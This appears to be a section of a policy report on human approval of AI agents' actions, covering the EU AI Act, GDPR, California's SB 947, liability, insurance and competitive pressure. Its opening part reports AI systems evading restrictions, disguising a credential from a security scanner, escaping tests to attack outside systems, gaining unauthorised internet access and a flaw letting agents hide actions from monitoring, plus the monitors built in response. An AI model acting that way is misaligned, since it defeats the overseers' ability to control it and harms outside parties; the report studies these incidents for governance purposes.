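OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one such pause. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company paused access after the model repeatedly looked for ways around restrictions and, in one case, disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

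Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long jobs. It also built a monitor that evaluates a whole session instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI therefore brought the model back under a form of what this report calls exception review.

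OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It did not publish a catch rate. By July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had noticed no serious evasion. The company was already adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

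A larger pause followed in August, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, stayed on hold longer. OpenAI also held back many other jobs involving its newest model, Astra, until they met a stricter security standard. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post "Path to Astra".

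In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments during the pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October.

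*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

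Anthropic paused some of its testing and training after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In the meantime it built an automated check. If a model tries to escape a test, the check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

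By 31 August both kinds of test had resumed, with outside testers asked to commit to new security practices. Most reinforcement learning had resumed too, but some high-risk training environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the automated check. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the same, relying on Anthropic's post. In a September follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it added tests that target it directly.

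Anthropic had imposed a longer stop in April, before these incidents, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and each repaired one had to pass a new review before it returned to use. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use. Anthropic responded by making it harder for reviewers to dismiss a warning.

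### Lasting limits and short stops

Most of the complete stops were short, but some of the limits that came with them had no end date.

| Case | Restriction | Latest known position | More human approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent kept away from live databases | Intended to be permanent | No |
| AWS, December 2025 | Peer review for access to live systems | No end date given | Yes |
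| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Two reviewers for critical changes | Planned for 90 days, outcome unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI, reported July 2026 | Internal use of one model paused | Limited use restored | Only when a monitor flags a session |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Security tests and riskier training paused | Tests and most training resumed | Yes, for some training environments |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and tool use paused | Resumed after 11 days, without internet access | None reported |

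Replit and OpenAI mainly reduced their agents' technical permissions and then let them keep working without step-by-step approval. An agent that cannot reach a live database or the internet is safer to leave alone, so a permanent limit on access may lead to more unsupervised work.

Amazon set an end date for its restrictions, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly set conditions for lifting theirs. A date keeps a temporary rule from staying in place because nobody revisits it, but the rule may expire before anyone has fixed the problem. A condition avoids that risk, but the company usually decides for itself when it has met the condition, and a company that earns nothing from a paused model has a reason to decide quickly.

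These cases are poor evidence of institutional throttling. Each restriction followed a failure or a known weakness, so at first it was ordinary prudence. It would become throttling only if it stayed in place after the problem was fixed, and none of the six cases clearly shows that. The parts of Anthropic's training still on hold in August were paused pending a review or a better check. Amazon's two-reviewer rule might count as throttling if it continued after the site had become reliable, but it is unclear from the public record whether it did.

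The sample is also likely to make restrictions look shorter than they usually are. OpenAI and Anthropic have staff who can build a new monitor in weeks, and both have reason to announce that work has resumed. An insurer or a retailer with a faulty agent might have to wait for its supplier, or might quietly stop using the agent, as Gartner's forecast of demotions implies many will. Companies may also hold back because of failures at other companies. Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge* reported in December 2026 that worries about agents exceeding their limits were stalling business investment in AI, but did not quantify the effect. A company that delays its first unsupervised agent for this reason has no incident or pause to report, so such caution would rarely appear in a list of public cases.

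## What law, liability and insurance require

Companies chose most of the restrictions on Amazon's, Replit's and the AI laboratories' agents voluntarily. Laws, courts and insurers can impose others, but few of these require an approval gate, where a person must approve an agent's decision before it takes effect. Some rules require only that a person be able to intervene, and others let the company run the agent as it likes but hold it responsible for the result.

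### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are products that already need outside safety certification, such as medical devices, and others are systems used in one of eight sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III. These areas include employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The duties would normally apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but not to the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not on the list.

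The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission concludes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the general definition of an AI system covers them, but it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 for products. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the first date by 16 months from August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

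Article 14 governs human oversight, and most of it concerns how the provider designs the system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. How much oversight is enough depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context, and none of these requirements means that a person must approve each action.

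The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. The drafters explicitly required approval before an action only for this use, which is good evidence that the general duty requires less than that.

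A lawyer could still argue that the general duty sometimes requires an approval gate in effect. If an agent's action is irreversible and takes effect within seconds, a person with a stop button cannot prevent the harm, and an approval gate may be the only oversight that works. No court has settled this, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 26 of the Act covers deployers, the companies that use these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Beyond that, the deployer can organise its staff as it chooses. Breaking these rules can bring a fine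 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

If a recruitment agent screened 10,000 applications a month and a person spent three minutes approving each result, the approvals would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time staff. Under Articles 14 and 26, the company could plausibly instead assign one trained employee to watch the rejection rates, read the flagged cases and halt the agent if something looks wrong.

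But the same articles let the agent's provider impose an approval gate. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, and Article 14 lets the provider meet its own duty by specifying oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If the instructions for the recruitment agent call for a person to confirm every rejection, its customers are legally bound to have someone do so. A provider worried about being blamed may well write cautious instructions, because its customers bear the burden of following them.

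A company can also become a provider without intending to. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a company that buys a general office agent whose terms clearly exclude hiring, then uses it to rank applicants, would have to design the oversight itself. If the seller markets the agent for every kind of work and excludes hiring only in the small print, the draft treats the agent as high-risk from the start. The guidelines will not be binding even once they are final.

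The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft guidelines, a company also cannot escape the high-risk category by keeping a person involved, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. A company that approves every decision its recruitment agent makes therefore has the same paperwork as one that monitors the agent, plus the cost of the approvals. The Act thus gives companies a reason to avoid high-risk uses, but little reason to choose approval gates over monitoring within them.

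### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples in the regulation's preamble include refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human involvement.

Three exceptions allow a company to decide automatically: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A lender relying on either of these two exceptions can therefore refuse 1,000 loans overnight without human review, provided that a competent employee reconsiders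 the cases of those who object. If 30 people object, an employee reviews those 30 decisions after they have taken effect.

A company that relies on none of the exceptions needs a person in the decision, and that person must do more than sign off on it. European data protection authorities have long required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The same year, the Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

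These rulings make poor review a legal risk. Reviewers in Anthropic's test stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, and a company whose staff performed like that would struggle to prove that its staff were really making the decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an approval gate may give reviewers only formal authority, while Article 22 requires real authority.

Lawmakers have begun to loosen these rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The AI Act amendment of July 2026 did not enact this proposal, which is in a separate bill. Britain has already loosened its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took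 effect in February 2026. The Act permits most such decisions if people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention, but it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health records.

California has moved the other way with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use any output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds misleading.

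SB 947 comes close to writing an approval gate into law. It requires a reviewer to corroborate the automated system's output, and a manager who just sees a productivity score of 41 and clicks "approve" has not done that. The employee must also receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated its output.

The law does not define "primarily relies". Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, which may be less than a careful review costs. But public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so an employer would be unwise to assume that skipping the review will cost only $500.

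SB 947 covers a small part of what a company does. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill of the same name. It would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). He also signed narrower limits for specific professions. AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Another law stops lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

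### Payments, contracts and trades

Companies deal with other businesses far more often than they fire people, and the law has accepted unsupervised software in those dealings for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 US states have adopted, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, but their definition of an electronic agent doesn't exclude an AI agent that negotiates.

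American accounting law is similarly permissive about payments. Companies listed in the United States must have internal controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A clerk's approval of one invoice is a specific authorization, and a written rule that the agent may pay known suppliers up to $500 could be a general one. The company would still have to show its auditors that the system enforces the limit. An auditor who insists on a human signature for every small bill is therefore going beyond what this statute requires.

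Regulators can require automated checks where people are too slow to approve each action, as in stock trading. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers with direct access to markets to run automated checks that block orders before they reach an exchange if they exceed preset credit limits or look erroneous. In August 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls but did not require people to approve orders, which would have ended automated trading.

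### Financial supervisors

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has published two documents relevant to AI agents. The first, its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, was published on 7 October 2026 and covers every financial institution and every kind of AI. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), boards must oversee AI risks with clear accountability. Institutions should apply controls in proportion to the risk, including human oversight, testing, monitoring and cybersecurity. Some of the expectations take effect in October 2027 and the rest a year later.

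The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that, under guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), institutions must consider how much autonomy a system has when they assess its risk. AI that decides on credit needs stricter controls than AI that proofreads emails, for which a basic usage policy is enough. A bank that gives an agent more authority should therefore expect to spend more on controls, but the guidelines as reported don't set a limit on autonomy. Institutions are also accountable for AI they buy from others. MAS guidelines carry no penalties of their own, though MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it judges how risky the firm is.

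The second document deals directly with agents. In July 2026, MAS and a group of banks and technology companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which proposes a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. SAFR is based on the premise that agents work too fast for people to intervene in practice, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). Software compares each proposed action with what the institution has authorised and sends only some actions to a person, so this is exception review rather than an approval gate. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is meant for agents that initiate payments, place trades or approve credit applications.

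SAFR doesn't oblige anyone to do this. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will contain. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance. For now, SAFR shows that a leading regulator is willing to help design a system in which most financial actions proceed without a person.

American and British supervisors have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. In December 2025 FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulatory body, warned brokers that agents might act without human validation or beyond their intended authority. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict them, but its report created no new legal requirements. US lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person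 or a machine made the decision, so an agent can refuse loans under that rule as long as the lender can explain each refusal.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies partly on rules that make named senior managers responsible for particular areas of a firm. If something goes wrong in an area, the regulator can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager can meet that standard without approving every payment an agent makes, but would want evidence that somebody tested the agent and set limits on it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for how their agents use personal data.

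Singapore also has a voluntary framework for companies in all industries, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Version 1.0 recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. IMDA concedes that continuously overseeing everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

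IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At one level, for example, the agent needs approval before making a payment, while at a more autonomous level it needs approval only for payments above a set amount. At the most autonomous level, the agent needs no approval, though the company may audit its work afterwards. IMDA leaves companies to choose between these levels based on their own assessment of risk.

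### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

A company that removes an approval gate usually remains responsible for what the agent does. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow that.

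Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it thought amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

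Despite its fame, the Air Canada case has limited weight as a precedent, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent that takes actions, because a company that connects an agent to its bank account has chosen to let it spend money. The decision did not require Air Canada to have staff approve the chatbot's answers.

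A company that omits an approval gate can be liable for the resulting losses if a reasonable company would have had one. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent. This test is nearly the same as the cost condition for a gate that stops no good actions, *p·c·L > r*. The main difference is that the court counts everyone's losses, not just the company's. If a misdirected $200 payment also costs the supplier $2,000, the expected loss per payment rises from $0.40 to $4.40. A $2 check, which previously cost more than it could save, then becomes worthwhile if the clerk catches more than about 45% of bad payments.

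Liability of this kind encourages companies to use approval gates that work and gives them little reason to keep ones that don't. It would hold agents back unreasonably only if courts treated the absence of a human signature as careless in itself, or if companies expected courts to do so. There are too few court decisions about agents to know whether this will happen.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive affects companies that make agents more than companies that use them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists it among the laws that providers of agents must comply with. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence.

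Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded. A consumer might therefore have a claim if an agent deletes family photographs, but a supplier that loses $5,000 because an invoice agent paid the wrong account has no claim under the directive. The directive generally does not apply to a company that only uses an agent, unless the company sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it.

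The directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when someone else's act or omission, such as a reviewer's careless approval, contributed to the harm. If a clinic's employee approves a dangerous instruction from a defective agent and a patient is injured, the patient can still recover the full amount from the manufacturer. The Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

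### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

The person blamed for a failure is not necessarily the party that pays for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which responsibility falls on a person who had limited control over an automated system. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes and gave less attention to how the automation had shaped them.

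In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators listed the driver's distraction first among the causes, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter the inattention that automation produces. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

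The driver did fail, and Elish does not argue that operators are never at fault. But the driver's employer had given her a job that people do badly, much like that of a clerk who approves hundreds of routine payments a day.

Green warned of this arrangement in government agencies, and an approval gate can create it in an office too. The clerk's recorded approval does little to help the company in a civil claim, because employers are normally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. But it can protect the managers who designed the process, because they can point to the clerk when the board asks what happened. Those managers may therefore want to keep a gate that catches almost no mistakes.

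California's rules for professionals may have a similar effect. A doctor who approves an AI's recommendation puts their own licence at risk, even if the hospital has allowed two minutes per patient. The AI Act's requirement that overseers have training, authority and support works against this, because a company that gives its reviewers no time to review has itself broken the law. The duty has not yet taken effect, so it is unknown whether regulators will enforce it that way.

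### What insurers exclude and require

Insurance can affect an approval gate through a policy's exclusions, its price and the conditions the company must meet to keep it valid. So far insurers have been most active on exclusions. Verisk, whose ISO forms many American insurers use as templates, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One, form CG 40 47, removes cover under a general liability policy for injury, property damage and certain other harms arising out of generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It is wider, applying to any actual or alleged use of AI.

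Neither exclusion depends on whether a person approved what the AI did, so a company with such a policy cannot regain cover by adding a human approver. But the exclusion leaves the company with more of its own losses, so it has more reason to pay for any control that prevents them, human or software.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for claims when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a standard for agents, called AIUC-1, and links insurance to certification under it. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, announced insurance on this basis after its agents were tested with simulated attacks. These products rely mainly on tests of how the agent behaves, which suits unsupervised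 agents because an insurer can use a measured error rate to set a premium.

No widely published insurance policy form appears to require a person to approve each action of an agent. Some companies may well face such a condition, because insurers negotiate many policies privately and their application forms may ask about oversight. The nearest common condition is in crime insurance, where many policies cover payments made to an impostor only if the company first verified any change of bank details, typically by calling the supplier on a number it already had. That condition covers one risky type of action and doesn't apply to routine payments. Whether an agent could make the call would depend on the policy's wording.

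A condition like this can make a gate worth keeping even if it never stops anything. In the earlier example of very large bills, 1 payment in 500 is harmful and costs $50,000, so the expected loss is $100 a payment. The table ignores the premium and assumes a $10,000 deductible, the part of each loss the company pays itself. A check costs $2.

| Insurance | Expected cost without a gate | Expected cost with a gate that catches nothing | Catch rate needed |
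|---|---|---|---|
| None, or AI excluded | $100 | $102 | 2% |
| Covered with or without a gate | $20 | $22 | 10% |
| Covered only with a gate | $100 | $22 | 0% |

Unconditional insurance weakens the case for the gate, because the insurer bears most of the losses the clerk would have prevented. If the policy requires approval, however, the company saves $78 a payment by having someone click "approve", whether or not they read the request. Insurers that adopt this condition without checking whether reviewers catch anything will preserve gates that do nothing for safety. An insurer has good reason to check, since it pays for the losses reviewers miss, but it may not have the data.

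### How much these rules forbid

Very few of the actions that companies give to agents legally require a person's approval first.

| Action | Must a person approve it first? | What the company needs otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a small bill from a known supplier | No | Controls that enforce its own rules |
| Place a stock order as a US broker | No | Automated checks before the order |
| Refuse an individual credit or a job in the EU | Yes, unless a GDPR exception applies | Usually human review on request; from December 2027, trained overseers too |
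| Refuse an individual credit in Britain | Usually no | Notice, and human review on request |
| Dismiss an employee in California, from July 2027 | Yes, if the employer relies mainly on AI | Little or no reliance on AI |
| Act on a remote face match in the EU, from December 2027 | Yes, by two people, with exceptions | – |

The laws that firmly require human approval all cover actions with serious consequences for an individual. Nearly half of the API calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, and none of these laws requires a person to approve an ordinary code change. A company could therefore comply with all of them and still let agents take the great majority of their actions without human approval.

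Otherwise, the law mostly adds costs. A company that uses an agent in hiring has to train overseers, keep logs and handle complaints. These costs are partly fixed, so they are hardest on small companies. A company that makes only a few dozen decisions a month may find it cheaper to leave them to a person. A large company can spread the costs over thousands of decisions, and has more to gain from reviewing only exceptions.

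California's rule is the clearest candidate for institutional throttling, because it would still apply if a system judged misconduct more accurately than managers do. Its supporters can answer that a person who loses a job is owed a decision by someone who has looked at the evidence, however accurate the system is. On that view, better agents are no reason to repeal the rule. The AI Act's oversight duty is more flexible, since a more reliable agent poses less risk and could justify lighter oversight.

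Uncertainty about the rules may hold companies back more than the rules themselves. Courts have yet to decide what "primarily relies" means or when a stop button counts as effective oversight, and MAS will not begin consulting on agents until 2027. In the meantime, a legal department that can veto a proposal can easily justify doing so, and a clerk's signature looks like easy protection even where no law requires one. The justification for a veto should weaken as courts and regulators answer these questions, unless they decide that a person has to sign.

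## Why approvals are dropped under competition and habit

The law leaves most approval gates to companies' own judgment, so many gates will last only while companies can keep them and stay competitive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that companies won't be able to do both. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power, because institutions would replace people for reasons that make sense to each of them. The paper predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind rivals that hand control to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete.

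Applied to approval gates, the argument has four steps:

1. Approvals cost time and money.
2. Companies that drop them gain on rivals that keep them.
3. The resulting losses come later or fall on other people.
4. Companies therefore converge on fewer approvals, including companies that would have preferred to keep them.

Kulveit and colleagues offer no data on approval gates, so each step needs support from elsewhere. They describe two further pressures. Companies stop investing in human skills that they expect to automate, so a company that plans to stop reviewing invoices has little reason to train new clerks, and its reviews may get worse before it ends them. They also quote an earlier scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another. If a supplier's sales agent gives its best terms to buyers who answer within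 seconds, a buyer that waits for a clerk's approval will miss those terms.

### When an approval costs a company customers

Approvals take time, and the delay matters more as agents get faster. Whether it threatens a company's survival depends on the work. The company in the invoice example spends $2,000 a month on checks. If its sales are $5 million a month, that is 0.04% of revenue, and a rival that saved the money could hardly use it to take customers away. But a bank that needs two days to approve a loan could lose borrowers to a competitor whose agent can approve one in a minute.

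The competitive argument for dropping approvals is strongest where customers are waiting for the result or where human review limits how much a company can produce. Review limits output in software development. In back-office work, often neither condition holds, and a company could keep a wasteful approval gate for years without its rivals noticing.

### The claim of 25% more output

The most direct evidence that companies gain by dropping approvals comes from Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode, the Claude Code setting that replaces most manual approvals with an automated check. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the difference, 100 developers using it would ship as many pull requests as 125 without it, and rivals would feel pressure to match that.

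Anthropic gives no method for this figure, and the difference could come entirely from who chooses auto mode. Suppose auto mode has no effect on output, and a company has 50 heavy users of Claude Code who each ship 12 pull requests a month and 50 light users who each ship 4. Suppose 40% of the heavy users and 20% of the light users turn on auto mode, which is roughly how full auto-approval differed between experienced and new users in Anthropic's earlier records. The 30 people using auto mode would then average 9.3 pull requests a month and the other 70 would average 7.4, a gap of about 26%.

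The comparison group is unclear too. Some people who don't use auto mode approve each command by hand, while others have switched off permission checks altogether. If many people in the comparison group had switched them off, the 25% can't measure only the time that approvals take. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools can raise the amount of code developers write far more than the number of finished releases.

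Anthropic's rollout of auto mode would allow a better test. From 14 August, auto mode was the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, but Enterprise customers initially had to opt in. Anthropic could compare how output changed on Team and Enterprise plans while the defaults differed, counting everyone on each plan whether or not they kept the new setting. A gain from fewer interruptions is plausible, but without such a comparison, the 25% figure is not a reliable estimate of it.

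### Losses that come late or fall on others

Competition does harm only if it leads companies to drop gates that are worth keeping. That can happen when a company bears only part of the loss. Let *x* be the share of the loss it bears. If the reviewer stops no good actions, the company will keep a gate when:

*p·c·x·L > r*

In the earlier base example, the expected loss is $10 a payment, so a clerk who catches half the harmful payments prevents $5 of losses with a check that costs $2. A company that bears the whole loss keeps the gate. If suppliers bear 70% of the loss, the gate saves the company only $1.50 a payment, which is less than the check costs, so the company drops it, even though this leaves the company and its suppliers $3 a payment worse off overall. A rival that drops its gate looks more efficient, but it has moved some of its costs onto its suppliers.

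The delay before an incident can mislead companies even when they bear the full loss. Suppose 100 companies each remove an approval gate and save $1,620 a month, but each then has a 1 in 600 chance every month of a $2 million incident. That risk costs each company about $3,300 a month on average, so removing the gate is a mistake. After three years, though, about 94 of the companies would have had no incident and would each be about $58,000 better off. Together, the 100 companies would have saved about $5.8 million and lost about $12 million.

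A manager who looked at rivals before deciding would mostly see companies that had dropped the approval gate and done well. An insurer that covered all 100 companies would also see the incidents, and could raise its premiums before the remaining companies dropped theirs. That depends on insurers covering these losses, and so far many have preferred to exclude them.

### The reply that AI is a normal technology

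The best-known opposing view is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations need time to change how they work. They also think organisations will remain in control of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues about approval gates more than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the benefit of automation. They predict that in most cases, either the reviewer will start approving actions without checking them or the company will lose to a less safe competitor. The two groups disagree about what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor regard approval of every action as one extreme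 form of oversight and expect companies to replace it with other controls, while Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can closely oversee AI work, given its speed and scale.

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for expecting control to survive. One is that organisations adopt AI slowly where errors could do serious harm, because a system that passes its tests can still fail in use. Their example is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their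 accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They believe safety helped determine which self-driving car companies succeeded. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

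Four companies is a small sample, and the paper leaves the case of one of them, Tesla, open. Because a regulator took away Cruise's licence, the example shows that control can be a commercial advantage when a regulator punishes companies that lack it. It is weaker evidence that customers would have punished Cruise on their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition has often reduced safety, as in American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. They argue that these races ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety, which in the formula above means raising *x*. But the dates they give suggest that some of these races lasted decades. Kulveit and colleagues could therefore be right about the years before regulators act, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what happens afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the more value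 a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that countries without the rule may pull ahead. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own counterexample is social media, where competition pushed companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds and regulators were slow to respond. They explain the difference partly by how easily people can trace a harm to its cause. A car crash damages the maker's reputation at once, whereas researchers still dispute what effects recommendation algorithms have had.

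The same distinction applies to agents' actions. If an invoice agent pays the wrong account, the supplier complains within weeks and the company usually has to pay again. If a lending agent wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant bears the loss and may never learn of the mistake. By this reasoning, competition threatens careful review of loan refusals more than careful review of payments, so the EU has some reason to protect human review of refusals in law.

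### Whether cautious or aggressive users set the pace

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 forecast, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look too much at hospitals and courts. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot today. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and notes that people often use such tools against company policy.

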